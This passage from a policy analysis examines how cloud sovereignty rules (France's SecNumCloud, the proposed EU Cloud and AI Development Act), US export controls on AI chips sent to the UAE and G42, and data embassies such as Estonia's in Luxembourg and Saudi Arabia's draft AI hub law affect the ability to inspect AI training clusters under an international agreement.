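For Bleu and S3NS the important test is SecNumCloud, a security qualification that France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. The current rules, in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), include a chapter on protection from non-European law:

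- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all of them together may hold no more than 39%.
- Non-EU shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint a majority of the board.
- A non-EU supplier, or one that a non-EU company controls, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes logs and administrators' identities where they contain information about customers.
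- Any outside supplier must either hold the qualification itself or leave the provider able to keep operating on its own. ANSSI defines this as relying on the provider's own skills or on services available from at least two other companies.

Microsoft could therefore own up to 24% of a qualified operator and supply all of its software, but it could not see the customers' data.

The provider must also store and process customer data, and run its administration, inside the EU. An engineer who has not passed the provider's background checks can make remote repairs only through a controlled gateway, while a vetted employee watches in real time and can block any action. Outgoing material such as billing records and fault logs has to pass through equipment that lets the provider inspect it and remove anything confidential. The provider must also be able to examine software updates before installing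 them.

S3NS obtained the qualification in December 2025, so the agency accepted that a service built on Google's software could meet its test. Qualification is temporary. In one qualification decision, ANSSI (2025) attested a service's protection from non-European law for three years.

If US prosecutors sent Google an order for the files of an S3NS customer, Google should have very little to hand over. S3NS is much better protected than the AWS cloud because Google does not own the operator and cannot instruct its directors. However, Google's software could in principle contain a hidden way to send data out, and no operator can examine every line of a major cloud provider's updates. Checks on outgoing traffic make such a leak harder to hide.

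The other weakness is that the European owners do business in the United States. As the Bank of Nova Scotia found, that can be enough for an American court to demand records held elsewhere. SecNumCloud limits who may invest in the operator, but these limits do not stop a French owner from having an American subsidiary that prosecutors could serve with an order. Such an order would face more obstacles, because the subsidiary would normally have no access to the French data and a French court could punish the parent for complying.

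A cut-off of updates is a more serious threat to this design. If the Commerce Department ordered Microsoft to stop supplying Bleu, the machines would keep working under the control of the operator's staff. The French rule on autonomy tries to guarantee this, but it does not specify how long the provider must be able to keep operating, and a guarantee of continued operation does not cover repairs. Without security patches, a cloud becomes dangerous for the sensitive public work it was built to serve. Replacing Microsoft's software with another American product would not solve the problem, and an equivalent European one may not be available.

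### The dispute over European rules

SecNumCloud is French, so supporters of strict ownership rules tried to extend them across the EU through the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been drafting the scheme since 2019. Starting in 2022, drafts required immunity from non-EU law for the highest level of certification. American companies objected, as did several member states that relied on them. By 2024 a new draft had dropped the requirement. In June 2026 the scheme was still not in force, and the Commission had promised only that work on it would resume.

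The Commission has since moved the ownership question into a separate law, on the ground that cybersecurity certification is not suited to sovereignty concerns. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels for cloud services sold to public bodies:

| Level | Main demand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | Significant separation of a foreign provider's European business | Independent auditor |
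| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries | Independent auditor |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain and no foreign interference | Independent auditor |

The table simplifies detailed, cumulative criteria and draws on law firms' summaries. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* predicts that about a fifth of public-sector work will fall at level 2, where an American provider might have to ring-fence its European operations. The AWS cloud looks like an attempt to meet this kind of demand. An operator such as S3NS seems a natural candidate for level 3, but its American software would probably keep it out of level 4, which requires full control over the software supply chain, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

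Public bodies would have to buy at least a level 1 service. For work related to public order, such as policing or defence, they would need level 2 or higher, and each government would assess which level was required. They could make exceptions if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the sovereignty levels are likely to be among the most disputed issues in those talks.

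A non-EU provider could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved its home state. That state would need, among other things, an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately and a market open to European clouds. It could not have measures that compel providers to disrupt a service or to enforce sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or member states' law. Such measures alone would disqualify the United States today. Chavez thinks the exception still gives Washington something to bargain for, since it could bind itself to clear rules on cut-offs and data demands and then ask for approval.

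The argument for European ownership is that an American parent must obey an American court whatever it has promised its customers, as Carniaux conceded, while a European owner has no such duty unless it comes under US jurisdiction some other way. Eurosmart (2026), a digital security trade body, therefore wants level 3 closed to every provider under foreign control, with no exception for approved countries. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, from an association of cloud providers in Europe, describes a loophole in which a European reseller could hold the contract and pass the tests while a foreign-controlled subcontractor supplied the service. CISPE says this would "launder" foreign control. The complaint comes partly from companies that would win business if the gap closed, but any ownership rule does have to specify how many suppliers down it applies.

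On the other side, BSA, a software trade group, told ANSSI in 2021 that security depends more on how a provider protects data than on where it stores them. It also doubted that the French requirements were compatible with EU law and trade commitments. Chander argues that foreign spies can get around ownership rules by hacking or buying data, and that the rules reduce competition and invite retaliation. Chavez warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros on services that still rely on American chips, software and updates. He would regard the levels as industrial policy if they still excluded American services covered by binding US assurances.

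These criticisms are persuasive about cut-offs, because a change of ownership does not enable a European company to write its own cloud software. They are less persuasive about data orders, because if the American company no longer holds the files and logs, an order can't obtain most of what it otherwise could. Spying would continue, but hacking a French operator is harder and riskier for a government than ordering an American company to hand over data. The proposal is also partly protectionist, since it would have public bodies favor bids that contribute to a European cloud and AI industry.

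### What the wall does to inspection

This protection also makes it harder to check compliance with an AI agreement. Suppose France and the United States both joined one, and American analysts suspected that a customer of a French-owned cloud was using Google's technology to train a forbidden model. An order to Google would produce little, because the French operator would hold the customer's identity, the usage logs and the stored weights. If the sovereign cloud works as intended, only the French government has easy access to this evidence, so France would have to produce it.

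SecNumCloud's rules would give French authorities a good deal of information. An operator must keep a list of its physical and virtual computing resources and review it at least once a year, which could help inspectors count chips. It must also store its infrastructure logs in the EU, and it must keep enough of its software's history to rebuild the system as it stood on a given date. A qualified auditor examines the service every year, and customers must agree in their contracts that ANSSI may audit it too.

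ANSSI's audits check whether the service meets the security standard, which doesn't limit what a tenant may train. Other parts of the standard would hinder an inspector. The operator must promise customers not to disclose anything about the service to third parties without their written consent, so a foreign inspector would need French law to override the contract. When a contract ends, the operator must give 21 days' notice and then erase the customer's data, and it must also delete technical data about the customer. A tenant that had finished a forbidden training run could therefore close its account and have the operator lawfully destroy much of the evidence. To prevent this, France would need a power to freeze records as soon as it received a complaint.

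The proposed EU law would give national authorities stronger powers for a similarly narrow purpose. They could demand information, inspect business premises, copy or seize records and question staff, but only to enforce the cloud rules themselves. Only the member state where the provider has its main establishment would have these powers, and the chips may be in another country. If a French company ran a data center in Poland, the French authority would be in charge and could ask its Polish counterpart for information located there. The Polish authority would normally have two months to reply, and a training run could be over by then.

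German companies run the AWS cloud, but a Luxembourg company signs the contracts with EU customers. A government looking for the responsible authority would first have to establish which of these companies counts as the provider. For that type of site, the US government might still try an order to Amazon. The results would be uncertain, but the order would at least give it a second way to check what Germany reported.

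Relying on the host state is most problematic when the tenant is a government body. Sovereign clouds exist largely for public administrations, including police and defence ministries, so France or Germany might have to supply evidence against one of its own agencies. Another party to the agreement would have little reason to accept that evidence without seeing how inspectors collected it. The problem is small today because frontier developers rarely train their largest models on these clouds. It would grow if governments required the same separation for large AI clusters, and providers already market their AI services as sovereign.

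## Control through chips and contracts in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE accepted American operators, investors and security conditions because it wanted American chips, whereas European governments have tried to keep American companies away from their data. The chips give the United States a separate legal claim to jurisdiction, which would apply even at a site with no American owner or operator, as in Case C.

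### How US export law applies to chips abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exports of commercial technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Items "subject to the EAR" include everything in the United States, "all U.S. origin items wherever located" and some foreign goods with controlled American parts. A chip shipped from California to Abu Dhabi therefore stays under American rules after the buyer has paid for and installed it.

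Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. BIS covers these chips through its foreign direct product rules, which apply to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. According to the law firm Covington, BIS extended these rules in January 2025 to the most powerful AI chips made anywhere, as long as their production has the required American connection.

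An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence to ship. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and exporters check a country's group to find out which rules apply.

Where BIS does require a licence, the requirement also covers later re-exports and in-country transfers of the goods. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within the same foreign country. If G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind Stargate UAE, sent its chips to Kenya, that would be a re-export, and selling them to a firm in Dubai would be an in-country transfer. Either could need permission from Washington even if no American took part. Continuing to use the chips is neither a re-export nor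 an in-country transfer, and renting them to a remote customer generally isn't either.

BIS also carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign company to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be. These visits need the host state's consent. To discourage refusals, BIS announced a policy in October 2022 under which it can add a company to a list of unverified buyers if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology.

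### Microsoft, G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus

American officials had long worried about G42's links to China. In 2024 the company gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, citing Bloomberg. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies also signed a binding agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. In Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, discussed this agreement and Microsoft's role.

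The arrangement gave the American company Microsoft a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. Microsoft has its own reasons to care about G42's conduct because it needs licences and goodwill from Washington, and its board member can ask questions that a foreign official can't. But a director relies on what management reports to the board, and a minority shareholder can't order the company to let anyone in.

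The two governments added a broader framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The two governments reserved the computing for large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and promised to strengthen the checks on who could use it. The UAE agreed to prevent the diversion of chips. It also agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

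Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The later phases are still only planned. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) estimates that the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now.

Approvals for the chips came much more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Including its share of the server, each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, so G42's allowance would use about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts and under 2% of the planned campus. As late as May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress,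 a Washington think tank, said the government had approved only a fraction of the promised chips and none had arrived (Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026)). According to Combs, the first Nvidia shipments were announced that same month.

The companies expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In late October The National reported that construction progress was still unclear, while an executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that construction had never stopped and that this phase was almost finished. Some OpenAI models already run on chips in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that they process food-import paperwork for the Abu Dhabi government, but it does not say that the chips are at Stargate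 UAE. The known work is inference (running models that are already trained), and there is no public evidence of frontier training there yet.

### The Iranian strikes

Drone strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to the business news service EnterpriseAM, the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, and it said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it helped supply intelligence to the US military. In April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site. Two people told Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

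None of the American legal claims over these sites, including those based on export licences, helped to protect them from drones. Amazon had no missile defences, and the UAE's forces had to defend the country's airspace. Emirati officials had to decide where it was still safe to build. American forces in the country could help, but they are there with the UAE's consent.

Emirati officials are now redrawing the plan for the campus. Reuters' sources expect a network of data centers around the country instead of one site, with some underground and the most sensitive possibly inside mountains. The plans also include interceptors, jamming equipment and backup power. These changes would make inspection harder because inspectors would have more sites to visit, satellites would see less, and the UAE would have a good security reason to restrict visitors. The data loss at AWS is also a reason for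 operators to keep copies of their usage logs elsewhere, since an attack could destroy the only evidence of what their chips had computed.

### The rule of July 2026

Four months after the strikes, BIS eased the export rules for the UAE in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS cited, among other reasons, the UAE's help in the war against Iran. It removed the UAE from the country groups for concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4), and moved it to Country Group A:5, which contains close American partners, including European countries, South Korea and India.

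For AI chips, the UAE did not get the full benefit of the move. A licence requirement from January 2025 still nominally covers the most powerful chips everywhere in the world, because the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule that created it but had not formally done so by July 2026. In practice, BIS enforces the requirement only for certain country groups and for companies with Chinese parents. Leaving group D:4 would have freed the UAE from it. BIS therefore announced that it would go on enforcing the requirement there, and it rewrote a similar one for somewhat less powerful chips to name the UAE. It then exempted a list of approved recipients:

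| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under the STA exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed, with favorable review | No | None |
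| Other companies | Licence needed | No | None |

The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception lets exporters send sensitive goods to trusted buyers in partner countries without an individual licence. It would cover the thermal cameras that guard a data center, for example. The law firm Steptoe notes that G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence but cannot use STA. The approval given to government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors.

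An exporter can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Microsoft could supply its own UAE subsidiary without a licence, but it would need one to send the same chips to an unlisted Emirati company. BIS's separate rules on dangerous uses still apply to listed companies, so an exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence user.

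Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy also review ordinary licence applications, so the new procedure involves fewer agencies and leaves more of the decision to senior political officials.

### Whether G42 will become an American company

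BIS put an unusual condition on G42 and Core42 in the introduction to the rule. If they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. BIS did not define a US company. The legal provision omits the condition, and both approvals expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Covington reads the two passages together and concludes that the approvals end unless the firms become American. On the provision's wording alone, though, G42 might restructure itself as a US company and still need BIS to act.

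The condition could require G42 to register a parent company in an American state, move its headquarters, or sell most of its shares to American investors. EnterpriseAM found that export control experts had never seen such a clause, and it suggested that G42 could also create a separate American-controlled board for the most sensitive parts of its business. The term "U.S.-headquartered" in the list of approved American companies may indicate what BIS meant, but BIS did not apply that term to G42.

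In July the Wall Street Journal's *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, carried by Hindustan Times, cited people familiar with the discussions as saying Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly US-owned. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks on selling a majority stake to American companies, without naming any buyer. G42 told EnterpriseAM in early November that it already had substantial American ties and kept its options under review, but declined to discuss its corporate plans. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. As of early November, neither G42 nor BIS had announced a deal or an extension.

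The form of the change would greatly affect jurisdiction. If American investors bought 60% of G42 but it stayed registered in Abu Dhabi, it would remain an Emirati company, and Washington would have to work through the new shareholders. If G42's parent became a Delaware corporation, the United States could order that parent to produce data, even if Emirati investors still owned it. The G42 sites that most resemble Case C would then become more like Case A.

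American status would damage part of G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they will keep legal and political control over their computing. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American status would "fatally compromise" this promise, because American law reaches the data that American companies hold abroad. European buyers raise the same objection to AWS and Microsoft.

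### What Washington can check

BIS has posted an export control officer to the UAE to help the local authorities catch smugglers who divert American goods, according to the Federal Register notice. An officer with access to a data center can check the chips' serial numbers against the exporter's records to see whether any are missing, but would learn little about what the chips were computing. The UAE decides whether the officer may visit, because the United States has no treaty right to enter Emirati data centers.

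Licensing allowed BIS to attach security and reporting requirements to the G42 purchases it approved in November 2025. The July rule contains no comparable requirements for the chips that G42 and Core42 now receive without a licence, though assurances they gave in other agreements may still bind them.

In February 2026 G42 announced a voluntary security framework that might partly fill this gap. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that it would use cryptographic tracking and user checks, and would give American officials "total transparency" over any improper access to G42's clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42 described its "intent to develop" the system. If G42 builds it as Helberg described, officials could monitor the clusters continuously instead of relying on occasional visits.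 But G42 would run the system that checks its own machines for misuse, and it could withdraw because the framework is voluntary.

The UAE has also made political promises. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and several other countries. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes a shared understanding of which technologies need protection and a commitment to protect them together, which is much weaker than an agreement to admit inspectors.

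Export controls are also poorly suited to enforcing an AI agreement because their main purpose is to keep chips away from hostile governments. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi that broke a treaty limit on computing, it might not break any export rule, because OpenAI is on BIS's approved list and the chips would be where BIS expected them. The list includes several of the companies most likely to train models of that size.

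### How much leverage remains after delivery

BIS can withdraw its approvals quickly because American law exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments. It could remove a company from the approved list with a new rule that took effect at once. This threat is strongest before the chips arrive. If G42's approval expired in April 2027, G42 would need a licence for new chips and for moving its existing ones to an unapproved company, but it could keep using the chips it had. BIS could also put G42 on the Entity List to cut off American repairs and software updates, which would degrade the machines over time without shutting them down.

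A known end date also gives G42 a reason to buy early. In July 2026 BIS gave it about nine months to order chips without asking permission, and Washington cannot later refuse to supply chips that G42 has installed by April 2027. Nvidia's production and the number of finished buildings limit how many it can install by then.

Most of the campus has not been built yet, so the UAE still needs far more chips than it has received. AI chips also age quickly, and G42 will want newer ones to stay competitive. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival matches Nvidia's current generation for training, and that chips from the American firms AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals. The United States would therefore keep a good deal of leverage as long as the UAE wants to run frontier AI, but would lose much of it if the UAE were content with the chips it had or if a Chinese supplier caught up.

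The UAE also has leverage. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, it hosts American forces, and its funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42's American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, also have influence in Washington and would lose money if chip shipments stopped. BIS could legally cut G42 off in a day, but an administration would need a serious reason to accept those consequences, and a disputed breach of an AI agreement might not be enough.

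### The case for the deals and the case against

Supporters first point to electricity, because new AI campuses in the United States can wait years for a grid connection. The National puts the queue at about 2,300 gigawatts of projects. The UAE can build faster because state-backed companies plan both the power plants and much of the demand. Microsoft and Nvidia also lobbied against the Biden administration's stricter rules, arguing that refused customers would turn to China. G42's decision to drop Huawei is fairly good evidence that chip access can win real concessions, although it came well before the July rule. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the Gulf and the American cloud companies now depend on each other too much for policy to reverse completely.

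Some critics doubt that the UAE can protect the technology it receives. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran does not prove that a country can keep a data center secure. Others object to putting so much advanced computing outside the United States at all. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what Washington got in return for relaxing its controls. Washington did get military help and investment pledges, but neither lets it see what runs on the chips. A better bargain would have granted licence-free status in exchange for binding rights to inspect the clusters and read their logs. Washington could still ask for both rights before April 2027.

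The Trump family's business ties make the bargain harder to defend. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, told a House hearing that the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Before the November midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers promised to investigate if they won control of Congress.

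No public evidence shows that the investment influenced the July rule, and the war is a plausible alternative explanation for its timing. The payment still matters because a few officials who answer to Trump now have discretion over which companies join the list, what counts as a US company and whether to renew G42's approval. If the United States vouched for G42 under an AI agreement, other governments would have reason to doubt those officials' judgment. They would also have reason to doubt the UAE's own assurances, since its national security adviser controls the company that inspectors would want to visit.

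## Data embassies and servers placed under foreign law

G42 can't keep its promise of legal control to foreign governments by itself, because only the host state can agree to keep its police out of a data center. A *data embassy* is a set of servers in one state that an agreement or statute places wholly or partly under the law of another, the *guest state*. It limits the host state's own power over the servers, whereas European sovereign clouds limit foreign governments' reach but leave the host's officials free to enter.

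A host state can promise not to use its police and courts against certain servers, as Luxembourg did for Estonia in 2017. It can also go further and let another state's law and courts govern what happens on them. A Saudi draft law would allow both.

### The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

Estonia wanted to keep copies of its essential government data abroad in case its main servers at home were attacked. On 20 June 2017, the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement to store the copies in Luxembourg. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) describes the site as a data center owned by the Luxembourg government. Estonia pays for the space and owns the equipment. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the agreement's full text and the government's comments on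 it.

Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable". Luxembourg may not search or requisition them, or seize them to satisfy a court judgment. Its officials, including judges, soldiers and police, may not enter without prior approval from Estonia's authorised representative. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate action, but a suspicion about what the servers were computing would be unlikely to qualify.

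Luxembourg must also protect the premises against intrusion and damage to the same standard as it protects itself. The government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's physical security standards. Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune "from every form of legal process", so a creditor could not get a court to seize the servers.

Under Article 6, everything Estonia stores in its Luxembourg data embassy counts as state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its official communications however it likes and send material by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the traffic. Luxembourg therefore could not lawfully read the traffic to make up for its lack of access to the stored data.

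Article 7, Luxembourg's main protection as host, forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law, but it gives Luxembourg no right to check compliance. If Luxembourg suspected a breach and talks failed, it could take the dispute to three arbitrators. If the two states had not appointed them within three months, either could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so.

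Either state can end the agreement by giving 24 months' notice. After that, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This provision seems intended for an occupation of Estonia, when someone might claim the archives on behalf of a government that Luxembourg did not recognise.

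Monaco followed with its own "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### How it differs from an ordinary embassy

The agreement stops Luxembourg's officials and courts from enforcing Luxembourg's law inside the room, but it does not replace that law or transfer territory. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction", which the text does not support.

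An ordinary embassy likewise remains part of the host state's territory, though people often call it foreign soil. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's police may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission, but diplomats must still respect local law.

Estonia could not rely on that convention alone. Lawyers at Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, explain that the diplomatic treaties cover only traditional missions and their staff and communications, so a state that used only those treaties to protect a data center would be taking a risk. The preamble to the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg calls the convention "not sufficient" for hosting data. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site draws heavily on the convention's privileges but is not legally an embassy.

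The two arrangements also differ in ways that would affect an inspector:

| | Embassy under the Vienna Convention | Estonia's data embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Whose territory | Host state's | Host state's |
| Entry in an emergency | No exception in the text | Agreement presumes consent |
| Staff | Diplomats have personal immunity | No personal immunity |
| Ending it | Host can expel diplomats at any time | 24 months' notice |

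For example, Luxembourg could question an Estonian technician who left the building, but it could not force a diplomat to submit to questioning. However, a host that suspects a diplomat of spying can send him home within days, while it has no comparably quick remedy against a server.

A state could also put a few servers inside its actual embassy. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy on the region, described this to EnterpriseAM as a "micro data center". The diplomatic convention would protect these servers more directly, but no embassy has the power supply for a frontier training cluster. Training a commercial model is also not a diplomatic function, so a government would struggle to argue that a campus full of AI chips is part of its mission.

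### Saudi Arabia's draft law

The Estonian agreement covers one government's backups. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is much broader and would allow many foreign states and companies to have their own law apply to servers in the country. The Saudi technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. CST (2025) announced that two of the law's three models were meant for major AI and cloud companies and their customers around the world.

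A "hub" is a data center in Saudi Arabia, or a physically separate and clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The three models differ in who runs the hub and how much authority Saudi Arabia gives up:

| Model | Who runs it | Whose law applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own use | The guest state's | Treaty with Saudi Arabia |
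| Extended hub | A company, for itself or its subscribers | The guest state's | Treaty, plus an agreement with the company |
| Virtual hub | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, that of the state where the customer is based | Saudi approval, but no treaty |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's data embassy. The treaty would set immunities for the premises, data, communications and equipment. Unlike Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia, it would also cover staff. Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency, such as a fire. The draft is less clear about extended hubs. Yates (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, reads it as applying the private hub's rules to them unless the parties agree otherwise, while CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on their privileges ambiguous. The uncertainty matters because a cloud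 company that wanted to train large models would most likely choose an extended hub.

The courts and authorities of a customer's home state would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content the customer stores or processes in a virtual hub. They could order the provider to preserve or disclose it, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, according to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025), a law firm's note on the draft. If a tenant from a member of an AI agreement trained a forbidden model in a virtual hub, its home state would have the host's advance consent to demand the weights. The CLOUD Act gives the United States no such consent. The provider's own chip inventory and usage logs are probably not customer content, so Saudi Arabia could presumably still order the provider to hand those over.

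Saudi Arabia would keep considerable power over all three. A new authority would approve and register the hubs and monitor whether they met international standards for security, privacy and lawful conduct. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, Saudi authorities could act against content in virtual hubs if they reasonably considered that hosting it could harm the Kingdom "or any other state". The Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest state ended.

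Protection would continue for a time after termination so that customers could move their data out. Pinsent Masons describes a minimum of 120 days for hubs in general, but Yates applies that minimum only to virtual hubs and says the period for other hubs depends on the treaty. A guest state gets a weaker guarantee than Estonia did, because the Saudi government could rewrite its own statute, while Luxembourg can't change the 2017 agreement without Estonia's agreement.

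CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the draft as a proposal that is not in force, and there was still no sign of its enactment in late 2026.

Which state is the guest could matter more than the immunities it receives. EnterpriseAM relayed a suggestion by Bloomberg that the United States could use Saudi data embassies to control computing power there and keep Chinese developers from reaching it through companies such as Humain. Placing a Humain cluster in a hub under American law would give Washington a much stronger jurisdictional claim than its usual one, which rests on the chips. If the United States belonged to an AI agreement, such a hub might be easier to inspect than a purely Saudi site.

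### What the Gulf states have signed

The UAE's announcements have gone further than its treaties. On 19 January 2026 it agreed with India to "explore the possibility" of digital embassies under mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said the two countries might first have to work out a regulatory framework (LatestLY's *India, UAE to Explore Possibility of Establishing 'Digital Embassies'*).

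The next day G42 launched a product with the same name. *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies, Greenshield to make AI sovereignty portable* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, compares sovereignty under the scheme to a flag that travels with a computing job. Agreements between governments would determine whose law applies, and G42's subsidiary Core42 would enforce that law through controls on access, data and security. The announcement links the scheme to the planned 5-gigawatt campus but names no government that has signed.

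G42 also relies on Microsoft's cloud for part of the service. An agreement between the UAE and a guest state would bind those two governments but would not stop an American court from ordering Microsoft to produce files within its control.

In late October 2026 EnterpriseAM reported that no Gulf state yet had a digital embassy, though Marks thought some negotiations had probably taken place. He said the main obstacle was that hosts are reluctant to accept sensitive work they cannot see. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought moving government data abroad would depend on reciprocity.

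### A training cluster that inspectors cannot enter

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacts the draft and then joins an AI agreement whose members must admit inspectors to large clusters. A cloud company from a state outside the agreement runs an extended hub near Riyadh, under a treaty that gives it the same protection as a private hub. The hub draws 100 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 chips of the type the US government approved for G42. Another member suspects that the hub is hosting a forbidden training run and asks Saudi Arabia to let inspectors in.

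Saudi officials could learn a fair amount from outside the hub. They would know from the register who ran it, and from customs records roughly how many chips had arrived. Electricity meters might show that the machines had run near full load for weeks, which would be consistent with training but would not prove it. The company's offices outside the hub would remain under Saudi law, so officials could demand any documents kept there, but a careful operator would keep its logs inside the hub.

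To go further, the officials would need permission from the guest state, which has no duty under the AI agreement to give it. The guest state could also forbid the company to cooperate, since its law governs the hub. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* notes that, for private hubs, the draft would make the guest state responsible for meeting international legal requirements. But a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so the training run might not break any rule that applied to the guest state.

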